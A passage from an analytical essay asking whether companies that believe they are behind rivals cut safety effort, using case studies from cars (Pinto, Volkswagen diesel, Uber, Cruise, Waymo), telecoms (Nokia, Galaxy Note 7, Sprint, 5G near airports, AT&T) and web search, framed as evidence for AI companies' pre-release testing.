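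Being technically behind best describes the company, but it is also the condition with the least evidence about safety. Lerner studied technical lag without measuring safety. Hill and Stein measured how carefully teams worked, but they did not measure which team was ahead. Their results make it plausible that an AI company would rush if it feared a rival's launch, but give no reason to expect the laggard to rush more than the leader.

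A direct test would compare an AI company's pre-release testing when it was ahead with its testing when it was behind. The lead changes often enough to provide both kinds of release. But only a few companies compete at the frontier, and their models and testing tools change between releases.

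## Cars: small cars, diesel engines and self-driving vehicles

Car companies have left better evidence of what their managers believed, because some had to hand over internal documents in lawsuits and crash investigations. The documents help show whether managers thought they were behind, whether they were right, whether safety effort fell, and whether something else explains any fall.

### The Ford Pinto

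In 1968 Ford was the second-largest carmaker in the United States, but it built no car there as small as the popular imports. Foreign makers had about a tenth of the American market, and Volkswagen alone sold more than 400,000 Beetles. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, started a project for a car that would weigh at most 2,000 pounds and cost at most $2,000. Ford launched it as the Pinto in September 1970, a day after General Motors launched its own small car.

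Iacocca thought American carmakers were in trouble. In April 1971 he and Henry Ford II visited President Nixon to ask for relief from safety rules. Nixon's taping system recorded Iacocca saying that the industry was on a downhill slide and that the Japanese were ready to take its business. The Pinto had been on sale for seven months by then, so the tape is weaker evidence of what Iacocca thought while Ford was designing the car. He was right that imports led in small cars, though Ford still sold far more cars in America than any foreign company.

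The fullest public account of the Ford Pinto's design is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, was hit from behind and caught fire. The fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The court described the Pinto as a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering. According to Mark Dowie's magazine article *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford allowed just under 25 months to develop it, when 43 months was typical. Because of the styling, the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash, less than in any other American car. European and Japanese companies preferred to put the tank above the axle in cars this small.

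When Ford crash-tested the design at 21 miles per hour, the tank came apart or leaked, and the results reached the executives who approved production. The Pinto was legal because the federal 20-mile-per-hour standard was still only a proposal. The court's account is the strongest version of the case against Ford, because Ford was appealing against a jury's verdict and the court therefore had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the victims.

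The rushed schedule can explain the tank's position, since moving it after the stylists had finished would have meant redesigning much of the car. But it poorly explains why Ford left out cheaper parts. The court listed a protective shield for $2.35 and a smoother axle housing for $2.10. For $15.30, Ford could have combined the smoother housing with a stronger rear structure, a better bumper and more crush space. These changes would have made the tank safe when hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car like the one that hit Gray. They would have cost less than 1% of the target price, or about $5.4 million for the roughly 350,000 Pintos of the first model year. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that management omitted or delayed the fixes to save money. Ford didn't improve the tank's protection in new cars until the 1977 models, when a federal standard took effect, years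 after the rush to launch had ended. Competition from imports therefore probably mattered more by keeping the price low than by shortening the schedule.

In 1973, Ford prepared a memo for the federal safety regulator about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It covered cars and light trucks from the whole industry and compared a cost of $137 million, at $11 a vehicle, with benefits of $49.5 million. It valued each life saved at about $200,000, a figure the regulator had supplied. Many people remember the memo as Ford's decision that paying for burned Pinto customers was cheaper than repairing the car. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects much of this story. Rollover leaks are a different problem from rear-end crashes, and the memo came too late to have influenced the Pinto's design.

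Schwartz also corrected the car's safety record. Dowie had estimated at least 500 burn deaths, while the regulator counted 27 deaths in rear-end fires. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on the road and were involved in 1.9% of fatal accidents with a fire. Their overall death rate was similar to that of other American small cars and lower than that of the Beetle or the Toyota Corolla. The Pinto seems to have been worse than the average small car only in rear-end fires, and someone who bought a Pinto instead of an import was probably no less safe overall. The trade publication WardsAuto later cited Schwartz when it corrected its own reference to exploding Pintos.

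Schwartz's corrections do not undermine the crash tests or some of the other documents. In the month of the White House visit, Ford managers discussed an engineers' report on how much the company would save by delaying even minimal fixes. An earlier report, from September 1970, found that the proposed standard would probably require Ford to move its fuel tanks somewhere safer, and that Ford had no plans to do so in future models. That report also covered larger Fords, which faced little competition from the Beetle. Ford may have treated fuel tanks this way as normal practice, in which case it would have done the same without competition from imports.

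### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's Beetle had once worried Ford, but by 2006 Volkswagen was struggling in America. It sold fewer than 240,000 cars there that year, about 35,000 of them diesels, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's lawsuit, *Complaint* (2019). Toyota sold about 107,000 Prius hybrids alone. The complaint alleges that Volkswagen had decided in 2005 to promote diesel in the United States instead of following Toyota and General Motors into hybrids. In 2007 a new chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, announced "Strategy 2018", a plan to make Volkswagen the world's largest, most profitable and most environmentally friendly carmaker by 2018, which implies that the company knew it was behind.

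These allegations never went to trial. A Volkswagen finance company paid about $49 million without admitting or denying them, and the SEC then dropped its remaining claims against Volkswagen and Winterkorn.

Volkswagen's admissions in its criminal case are stronger evidence. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced in January 2017 that the company had agreed to plead guilty to three felony charges for cheating on emissions tests with about 590,000 cars. Software in the cars recognised the fixed pattern of speeds in the official laboratory test. It ran the pollution controls properly during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe.

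In its plea agreement, Volkswagen accepted as true a statement of facts that explains the cheating. In 2006, supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter limits due in 2007 and attract enough American customers. That explanation mentions customers and regulators but no rival. The Justice Department also described how cheating helped Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, make cars with a larger diesel engine more attractive to customers. Audi cleaned the exhaust with a fluid carried in a tank. By using less of it on the road, Audi could fit a smaller tank, leave more room in the boot and let owners drive further between services.

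The dates also make it unlikely that the race with Toyota for first place started the fraud. Volkswagen admitted that the conspiracy began around May 2006. That November, a supervisor told engineers to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. Winterkorn became chief executive two months later and then announced Strategy 2018. The SEC alleges that Audi had been using such software in Europe since 2004. Volkswagen chose diesel over hybrids in 2005, before the conspiracy began, and that choice may have left managers unwilling to admit that their alternative to the Prius didn't work.

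Strategy 2018 may have made it harder to stop. According to the SEC, the head of engine development argued in November 2007 that Volkswagen shouldn't sell the cars without better exhaust hardware. Board members objected that the changes would cost much more and delay production, and nobody approved them. Lower-level engineers had objected the year before, and supervisors had overruled them.

Volkswagen kept cheating even when it was doing well. By the SEC's figures, its American diesel sales rose from about 43,000 in 2009 to more than 111,000 in 2013, the year a supervisor approved a change that made the software better at recognising a test. Volkswagen was still selling cars with the software in mid-2015, when it passed Toyota to become the world's largest carmaker. By then, switching to engines that passed without the software would have raised questions about the old ones, so fear of being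 caught explains the last few years better than worry about losing to Toyota.

The fraud could also have misled competitors. An engineer at another company who compared a diesel built without cheating with Volkswagen's published results would have concluded that Volkswagen was ahead, even though it hadn't solved the problem either.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

Google was the clear leader in self-driving cars. It began its project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Uber was a challenger, established in ride-hailing but new to self-driving.

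The evidence of what Uber's managers believed is unusually clear. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, told Business Insider in 2016 that Uber would cease to matter if it wasn't at least level with the leader in developing self-driving cars. The engineer Anthony Levandowski told Kalanick in a message that they were in a race and that second place was the first loser. The message became evidence when Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets. Uber's managers were right to think the company was behind. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber's cars in Arizona had difficulty averaging 13 miles between interventions by the human driver, while Waymo's test cars in California had averaged about 5,600. Uber hoped to carry passengers without a driver by the end of that year.

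On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main record of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but kept reclassifying her, because Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software also delayed braking by one second to prevent false alarms. The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber had switched off its built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing this layer of protection.

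The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at her phone. It blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and too few safeguards to keep operators paying attention when the car usually drives itself. Uber also had too few people with a background in managing safety. A few months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and a second operator might have noticed the phone. This cut is the clearest fall in safety effort in any of these cases, because it can be compared with Uber's own earlier practice.

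It is harder to show that the race with Waymo caused the reduction. Using one operator instead of two also saves money, and Uber had an engineering reason to switch off Volvo's systems, because two programs that brake independently can interfere with each other. Lax regulation made these changes easier. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations for operating without a permit, and the NTSB also faulted Arizona's oversight. By late 2017 Waymo, the leader, was driving in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel, so it used fewer operators than Uber, though its cars needed far less help.

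After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and then started again with two operators. In December 2020 it agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

### Cruise and General Motors

Cruise is a better test of how incumbents behave, because General Motors (GM) owned most of it. GM hoped Cruise would help turn it from a traditional manufacturer into what Fortune (2024) called "a transportation company of the future". In 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

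It is less clear that Cruise's managers thought they were behind. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that insiders blamed a culture, led by chief executive Kyle Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. Vogt reportedly wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber dominated its smaller rival Lyft, but that ambition does not show whether he thought Cruise was behind, level or ahead. Outside measures of Cruise's position were also mixed. By the autumn of 2023 it was running driverless cars in more cities than Waymo, but in August a California regulator had made it halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

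On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, injuring her seriously. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told regulators and the press. The firm found no intentional deception, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, a full video of the accident in meetings with officials, but technical problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging. Cruise acknowledged in its summary of the findings that nobody from the company told the officials about the dragging aloud. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that had blamed Cruise for the first collision.

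Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, poor coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a failure to understand what Cruise owed the public. It did not list competition with Waymo as a cause. The firm mainly investigated disclosure, so its findings can't show whether Cruise had tested the cars less than it should have. The Intercept reported in November 2023, from internal documents, that Cruise had kept its cars on the road despite knowing they had trouble recognising children. Cruise disputed that its cars put children at risk.

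Threat rigidity, the tendency to take in less information under threat, fits how the leaders behaved in the days after the accident fairly well. They concentrated on a hostile story in the press and neglected what the regulators most needed to know. But they were responding to the threat of bad publicity and lost permits, which would have worried even a company with no competitors.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Vogt resigned in November. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand. GM left the race, as Uber had, which is consistent with the third prediction about laggards. But both companies left after a crash, so it is hard to tell how much being behind contributed to their decisions.

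### Waymo's failures as a leader

Waymo outlasted both companies and became the largest American robotaxi operator, but it had safety problems too. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned its cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state once that year.

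Besides the freeway ban, Waymo had several recalls. It had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Carscoops reported that by the end of November Waymo had issued two more recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

These failures don't show that Waymo cut its safety effort. It had carried passengers on city streets for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The ban applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A large fleet also has more chances to fail, and its cars can be bad at construction zones but still safer than people on average. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million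 driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo may not have felt secure, either. Tesla had started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and Waymo went from offering no public freeway rides to offering them in five areas in about a year. It isn't clear whether Waymo expanded quickly because its managers feared Tesla or because they thought the cars were ready. But if Uber's cars in 2018 or Cruise's in 2023 had driven into construction zones, many people would have blamed the race with Waymo, and that explanation can't apply to Waymo.

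### Asking the government for help

Carmakers that feel behind have also turned to governments. After fuel prices jumped in 1979, American buyers wanted smaller cars, and Japanese companies had them ready. Ford lost about $1.5 billion in 1980, and Chrysler survived on government loan guarantees. Ford and the United Auto Workers, the main car-industry union, asked the US International Trade Commission for protection from imports. General Motors, the largest American carmaker, did not join. The commission refused by three votes to two, because a majority thought the recession and the shift to small cars had done more damage than imports had. Political pressure continued, and in May 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year.

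Trade limits don't reduce safety effort by themselves, but the government also gave carmakers relief from safety rules. One rule would have required airbags or automatic seat belts. The transport secretary reopened it in February 1981, partly because of the industry's difficulties, and the regulator delayed it in April and cancelled it in October, according to the US Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Court found the cancellation unlawful because the regulator hadn't properly explained it. For a time, American carmakers, who knew they were behind, no longer had to prepare a safety feature that could have saved thousands of lives a year.

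However, the companies had opposed airbags since around 1970, when they still dominated the American market. Their later losses probably made officials more willing to listen, rather than changing much about what the companies wanted from the government.

Toyota lobbied from a much stronger position. In 2022 it sold about 10 million vehicles, but only about 24,000 were fully electric, while Tesla delivered 1.3 million electric cars. In 2019 Toyota supported the Trump administration in a lawsuit over California's power to set its own emissions rules. The New York Times reported in 2021 that a senior Toyota executive had also urged congressional staff not to push for a rapid switch to electric cars. Toyota argued that hybrids could cut emissions sooner in places with few chargers. Akio Toyoda, its chairman, predicted in 2024 that fully electric cars would never take more than 30% of the market.

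If Toyoda meant it, Toyota was behind in electric cars but barely saw itself as behind, because its chairman thought competitors had chosen the wrong technology. Toyota also had a profitable hybrid business to protect, much like the disk-drive makers that were slow to replace their own products. The rules would have limited pollution and had little to do with crash safety, so this case shows how a company behind in one technology lobbies. It provides no evidence that the company tests its cars less.

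### The merger that failed

When Honda and Nissan announced merger talks in December 2024, Honda's chief executive, Toshihiro Mibe, pointed to the rise of Chinese carmakers and said the companies needed to be able to fight them by 2030 or they would be beaten. Both companies were clearly behind in electric cars. BYD, a Chinese company, sold about 1.8 million fully electric cars in 2024, far more than Honda and Nissan combined.

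A merger could have let Honda and Nissan share the cost of batteries and software, and so reduced the pressure to save money elsewhere, including on testing. But Honda was profitable, while Nissan had just announced 9,000 job cuts. Honda proposed making Nissan a subsidiary, Nissan refused, and they ended the talks in February 2025. They kept an earlier agreement to work together on software and electric cars. Three months later Honda cut its planned spending on those technologies by 30% and put more emphasis on hybrids. Honda thought it was behind and responded first by seeking a partner and then by partly withdrawing, neither of which required it to weaken its crash tests.

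| Case | Did managers think they were behind? | Were they? | Safety effort | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | Yes, in small cars | Yes in small cars, no in total US sales | Ford tested the tank but left out cheap fixes | Price limit; normal practice at Ford |
| Volkswagen diesel | Probably, in US sales and against hybrids | Yes at first; passed Toyota in 2015 | Cheated on emissions tests | New limits it couldn't meet; software Audi already had |
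| Uber (challenger) | Yes | Yes | Fell from two operators to one; Volvo's braking off | Cost; weak safety culture; lax regulation |
| Cruise (GM) | Unclear | Depends on the measure | Kept expanding; failed to tell officials about the dragging | Poor leadership; hostility to regulators |
| Waymo, 2026 | Unclear | No | No clear cut; paused freeway rides beyond California | Hard driving conditions; large fleet |
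| US carmakers, 1981 | Yes | Yes, in small cars | Government delayed and then cancelled an airbag rule | Industry had long opposed the rule |
| Toyota and electric cars | Perhaps not | Yes, in fully electric cars | No known cut in testing; opposed rapid electric-car rules | Hybrid sales to protect |
| Honda and Nissan | Yes | Yes, in electric cars | No known change | Nissan's losses drove much of its response |

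## Telecoms: handsets, 5G networks and mergers

Telephone companies have competed as hard as carmakers, but mostly over products that couldn't hurt anyone. Among the best-known cases, only Samsung's battery fires and the dispute over 5G near airports concern physical safety. Nokia's decline, the merger of Sprint and T-Mobile, and AT&T's lobbying in 1976 concern competition. Nokia's decline is still worth examining because its managers have described in unusual detail what they believed about their rivals.

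### Nokia after the iPhone

When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 Nokia's share had fallen to 34% and Apple's had risen to 16%. Nokia still led on sales, but its best phones were clearly worse than Apple's. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) reconstructed what happened from 76 interviews with Nokia executives, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

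Nokia's executives were worried in private. The company knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive kept demanding a touch-screen phone. One executive said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would run software based on Apple's computer operating system. But executives hid their fear in public, partly because they thought admitting the weakness of Nokia's system, Symbian, would hurt sales. In November 2008 the chief executive compared Nokia with Google's new Android system and said, "Definitely, we are ahead." A researcher who relied on such public statements would have concluded that Nokia's leaders felt secure.

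Most middle managers thought Nokia was ahead. They compared rivals' current phones with the ones Nokia was still planning, and several dismissed the iPhone because it lacked 3G, the fast mobile data of the time. They feared their bosses more than their rivals. Former staff described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues. One software manager lost some responsibilities after saying a schedule was impossible, while others promised to meet it.

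Many therefore hid bad news. One supervisor told a manager to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better, and then showed the chart to senior executives. A software team that expected to be late kept quiet, hoping another team would admit a delay first, which would give them six more weeks. Executives also distorted information by pressing for speed without explaining how serious the outside threat was.

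The people who understood the competition therefore didn't know the state of Nokia's software, and those who knew the software underrated the competition. One executive recalled that phones arrived a year or two late, although people in meetings always said they were a month or two from completion. An improvement that needed six months looked like a long delay, so nobody started it. The executives knew a rival threatened them, but they were wrong about their own company and so underestimated how far behind they were. Few of them knew enough about software to spot the problem by trying a prototype.

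The case only partly fits the theory of threat rigidity. Vuori and Huy argue that the executives kept their strategy because they received reports that it was working, not because fear had narrowed their thinking.

The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had failed. But both groups made unflattering admissions. Executives said they had pushed too hard, and middle managers said they had misled the executives. Vuori and Huy also found notes and a consultant's report from 2005 to 2007 that already described fear or a lack of courage at Nokia. They sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers and especially asked for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them agreed. Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline.

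Pressure affected Nokia's care over its products in different ways. In 2009 it launched the N97, its answer to the iPhone, and one executive called the phone's quality a "total fiasco". The next year, when it was further behind, Nokia tested the N8 extensively and repeatedly postponed the launch, and the phone came out about a year late. Neither phone was dangerous, so they are evidence about quality rather than safety effort. But a warning about a dangerous fault would have had to pass through the same frightened managers as a warning about a delay.

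### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung, which overtook Nokia as the largest phone maker in 2012, began selling the Galaxy Note 7 on 19 August 2016. Two weeks later it recalled all 2.5 million phones because some of the batteries had caught fire. Replacement phones caught fire too, and Samsung abandoned the model in October. By then the company had received 96 reports of overheating batteries in the United States, including 13 reports of burns.

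Many people blamed a race with Apple, which launches its new iPhones each September. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that Samsung's executives had brought the launch forward and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. AppleInsider reported that the launch was moved up by ten days, and cited a supplier who complained that Samsung kept changing the specifications. Fortune (2016) reported that Chang Sea-Jin, a business professor who had written a book about Samsung, told Reuters that the company seemed to have "rushed a bit". Chang was an outsider and was guessing. Samsung replied that it prepared its products extensively before release.

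Samsung may well have hurried, as these reports say, but they don't describe a company that thought it was behind. According to 9to5Mac's *Samsung's exploding phones the result of a rush*, the executives had heard that the iPhone 7 would be a dull upgrade, were confident in their own phone and saw an opportunity to press their advantage. Samsung was also selling nearly twice as many smartphones as Apple, and its phone business was recovering after a weak period. Apple, however, earned most of the industry's profit.

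In January 2017 Samsung published the results of an investigation that had tested about 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, with help from outside engineering firms. The investigation found different faults in the batteries from Samsung's two suppliers. The casing of the first supplier's batteries left too little room at one corner and bent the electrodes, which could cause a short circuit. In the second supplier's batteries, badly finished welds could pierce the layer separating the electrodes, and some batteries lacked a piece of insulating tape.

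Neither fault proves that Samsung hurried. The battery held 3,500 milliamp-hours, compared with 3,000 in the previous model, so the tight casing may have come from an ambitious design that a longer schedule would not have changed. Bad welds also occur in factories under no special pressure. The change in schedule was small, too. Samsung unveiled the Note 7 eleven days earlier in the year than its predecessor but put it on sale only two days earlier.

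The second fault is more clearly linked to haste, but the haste came after the recall. The Wall Street Journal reported that the fault arose when the supplier quickly raised production to replace the recalled phones. Samsung then added an eight-step battery check that included X-rays, which suggests that its earlier checks were too weak, though they may have been just as weak for previous models. Showing that Samsung reduced its safety effort would require comparing its test plans for the Note 7 and an earlier phone, which it hasn't published.

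### Sprint says it is too weak to compete

A company usually has reasons to hide that it is behind, as Nokia did, but one seeking permission to merge with a competitor has a reason to exaggerate how far behind it is. In April 2018 T-Mobile, the third-largest American mobile carrier, agreed to buy Sprint, the fourth-largest, for $26.5 billion. Sprint told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, that it couldn't compete effectively without the deal, as Fierce Network's *Sprint is in big trouble* reported.

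The merger looked illegal by the usual test. Regulators square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so a market split equally between four companies scores 2,500. They presumed that a merger would harm competition if it raised the score by more than 200, to above 2,500. By one estimate, this merger would raise the score from 2,631 to 3,045. The Justice Department still approved the merger, on condition that T-Mobile sell assets to DISH, a satellite television company, to help DISH build a fourth national network. A group of states sued to block the deal.

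Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the companies in *New York v. Deutsche Telekom AG* in February 2020. He accepted that Sprint's poor network and weak finances made it a less important competitor than its market share suggested. Courts rarely accept this "weakened competitor" defence, according to the Georgetown Law Technology Review, and it was one of several grounds for the decision. Marrero also thought that the merged company would compete harder and that DISH would help to replace Sprint. The states suggested that, instead of merging with each other, the companies could buy more radio frequencies, build more small antennas or merge with DISH. Marrero found none of these options practical in the short term, according to RCR Wireless News' *Insights from the Sprint/T-Mobile US merger ruling (Part 3)*.

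Marrero gave more weight to the executives' testimony than to the economists' models, as the law firm Weil (2020) noted. Executives know their company best, but these executives wanted the merger. Similar predictions had failed before. In 2011 AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile, then the weakest of the four, and argued that T-Mobile had no clear path to the next generation of networks. Regulators opposed the deal, and T-Mobile later gained more subscribers than any rival. It had some help, including a large payment from AT&T for the failed merger and its purchase of a smaller carrier.

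The evidence on prices since the merger is mixed. Thomas Hazlett and Robert Crandall, who defended the deal in a 2024 article for the Cato Institute, found that wireless prices fell by 9.8% relative to other producer prices in the three years before it and by 15.3% in the three years after. But those later years included the highest American inflation in four decades. A plan that stayed at $50 while other prices rose by 18% would show a relative fall of about 15%. According to the International Business Times, T-Mobile had also promised not to raise prices for existing customers for three years, a period that almost exactly matches the three years after the merger in Hazlett and Crandall's comparison. An ICLE brief recounts that several senators complained in 2024 of slower price falls, and of increases after such promises expired.

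The consultancy Rewheel blamed the merger for high American prices. It found that monthly prices were two to three times higher in markets with three networks than in those with four, according to PhoneArena. That comparison doesn't isolate the merger's effect, because the markets also differ in things like wages and the cost of building networks.

Investment and network quality are better arguments for the deal. Hazlett and Crandall report that the national carriers invested $58.9 billion in 2018 and 2019 and $63.5 billion in 2020 and 2021. By July 2023, T-Mobile's average 5G download speed was more than twice that of Verizon or AT&T. However, DISH never became a serious fourth competitor, and in 2025 its parent company agreed to sell AT&T much of its spectrum (the right to use certain radio frequencies).

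### 5G near airports

T-Mobile's merger with Sprint left the two traditional market leaders, Verizon and AT&T, behind in 5G. T-Mobile held 298 megahertz of spectrum after the merger, compared with Verizon's 148 and AT&T's 115. Sprint had owned a lot of mid-band spectrum, which carries large amounts of data over a useful distance. Fortune (2021) reported that Verizon's 5G used either crowded lower frequencies or very fast higher ones that barely covered parts of 67 cities.

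In an auction that ended in early 2021, Verizon spent about $45 billion and AT&T about $23 billion on mid-band frequencies called the C-band. An analyst told S&P Global that both companies were reacting to T-Mobile's better 5G network. That is an outsider's opinion, but the prices the companies paid suggest their managers agreed.

Aircraft use nearby frequencies for radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground and which pilots rely on to land in poor visibility. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), feared that 5G signals could cause false readings. By its own account, it had raised concerns since 2015 and sent a letter in 2020 asking for the auction to be postponed, but another government agency failed to pass the letter on to the FCC's official file.

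Verizon and AT&T planned to switch on the new 5G service on 5 December 2021. In November they agreed to wait until 5 January 2022. On 31 December the government asked for up to two more weeks. The companies refused on 2 January and called the proposal "an irresponsible abdication of the operating control" that their networks needed, according to Lincoln Daily News' *AT&T, Verizon CEOs reject U.S. request for 5G deployment delay*. A day later they agreed to wait until 19 January.

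Verizon and AT&T made a reasonable case that their networks were safe. In a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Verizon and AT&T will delay 5G C-Band rollout*, they pointed out that the frequencies they were about to use were at least 400 megahertz away from those of the altimeters. The FCC had already found its own limits sufficient. According to Fierce Network, the companies also offered to copy French restrictions near airports for six months, which would make signals at least ten times weaker on runways and during the last mile of a landing. The FAA replied that 5G and aviation had coexisted abroad because operators had reduced power near airports and the two industries had worked together beforehand.

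The extra two weeks were valuable. In that time, safety experts found that interference could stop a Boeing 787's engines and brakes from switching to landing mode, which could prevent the plane from stopping on a wet or snowy runway. The FAA also studied the location and power of the transmitters. On 5 January, none of the 88 most affected airports would have been open for landings in poor visibility. By 16 January, the FAA had cleared 45% of the US commercial fleet to land in those conditions at as many as 48 of them. The FAA's head later told Congress that the companies had been slow to provide the data the agency needed (S&P Global, 2022).

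In *Immediate Action to Address 5G Interference with National Aviation System* (2022), a letter sent through their trade group on 17 January, the airlines asked for urgent action on the interference. The next day Verizon and AT&T agreed to leave more transmitters near airports switched off, and on 19 January they launched the service elsewhere. By 27 January the FAA had cleared about 90% of the fleet for most landings in poor visibility, largely without changes to the aircraft. This supports the phone companies' view that most altimeters were safe, though airlines had to fit filters to the others or replace them. The phone companies kept some limits in place until July 2023 and then accepted weaker ones until 2028. No investigator is known to have blamed a crash on C-band 5G.

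Verizon and AT&T resisted a safety delay while they were behind, but eventually waited 45 days and accepted tighter limits than the FCC required. Competition with T-Mobile was probably one reason for their hurry, but they had also spent almost $69 billion. At a 5% annual return, that would earn about $290 million a month, so a market leader that had paid the same would also have wanted to start quickly. T-Mobile is not a useful comparison because it never had to choose between a fast launch and this risk. Its main 5G frequencies, inherited from Sprint, were much further from those of the altimeters.

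### AT&T's bill of 1976

The AT&T of the 1970s was a different company, with a near-monopoly on American telephone service. (One of its former subsidiaries bought it in 2005 and took its name.) MCI, a small competitor, already sold businesses private lines between cities, and in 1975 it introduced a service close to ordinary long-distance calling. The next year AT&T backed the Consumer Communications Reform Act, which opponents called the Bell Bill after AT&T's Bell System. The bill would have made it very hard for new companies to offer services AT&T already provided, and would have let AT&T buy competitors.

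AT&T wasn't behind MCI on any measure. It had more than $30 billion in annual revenue, while MCI had less than $100 million. AT&T's managers feared losing the most profitable routes, and they argued that income from long-distance calls kept local service cheap. Nothing suggests they expected MCI to overtake them, so AT&T was a leader afraid of losing business rather than a company that thought it was behind. Well over a hundred members of Congress sponsored the bill, but it never passed. MCI won a court case in 1977 that gave it the right to offer its service, and the government's antitrust case led to the breakup of AT&T in 1984.

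The bill also covered telephones and other equipment made by AT&T's competitors, and would have moved control over them from the FCC to the states. AT&T had argued for years that such equipment could put dangerous voltages on the lines and injure its repair workers. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed in 1970 that the danger was real but thought a certification scheme could deal with it, and the FCC adopted one in 1975. When Ford was worried about imports, it asked for looser safety rules to reduce its own costs, whereas AT&T stressed the dangers because strict rules on outside equipment would mainly have burdened its competitors.

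## Web search: Microsoft, Google and the arrival of chatbots

Microsoft spent more than a decade far behind Google in web search, and its managers knew it. In June 2009 its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said, "We should have been earlier in search" (quoted in Sellers, 2009, *Why Microsoft and Yahoo had to do a deal*).

Microsoft first tried to catch up by buying Yahoo, the other large search company. Yahoo turned down Microsoft's $47.5 billion offer, according to The Independent's *Microsoft and Yahoo make their move in search of Google's crown*. Google then made its own advertising deal with Yahoo, but the two companies dropped it when the US government threatened to sue. Together, they accounted for at least 90% of each market involved, according to the Department of Justice's *Yahoo! Inc. and Google Inc. Abandon Their Advertising Agreement*.

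In July 2009 Microsoft settled for a ten-year deal in which its search engine, Bing, would run the searches on Yahoo's sites, and Yahoo would keep 88% of the revenue from them for the first five years (Microsoft, 2009). Yahoo could stop paying for its own search technology and expected about $500 million a year in extra operating income. The European Commission's *Microsoft/ Yahoo! Search Business* (2010) treated the deal as a merger because Yahoo was in effect giving up its ability to compete in search.

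Regulators allowed the search deal between Microsoft and Yahoo because both companies were weak in search. Bing had 11.3% of the American market and Yahoo 17%, according to Boulton (2010), in *Microsoft, Yahoo Search Deal Cleared by DOJ, EU*. In Europe, their combined share was generally below 10% (SCL, *EU Competition Round-up*, 2010). The Department of Justice expected the extra searches to improve Bing's answers to rare queries and make it a stronger competitor to Google. That didn't happen, and a federal court later found that Google handled 89% of American searches in 2020 and Bing about 6%.

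Microsoft also turned to competition law, complaining to the European Commission in March 2011 that Google was shutting out competitors. Microsoft's *Adding our Voice to Concerns about Search in Europe* (2011) gives six grounds, including that Google kept other search engines from properly indexing YouTube and that its contracts barred major European websites from offering a competitor's search box. Microsoft said it had never filed such a complaint before, though Redmondmag's *Google Blocking Search Competitors in Europe, Microsoft Claims* (2011) traced an earlier one to a Microsoft affiliate. In 2016 the two companies agreed to stop complaining to regulators about each other, according to Reisinger (2016), in *Microsoft and Google Say They'll Play Nice With Each Other*.

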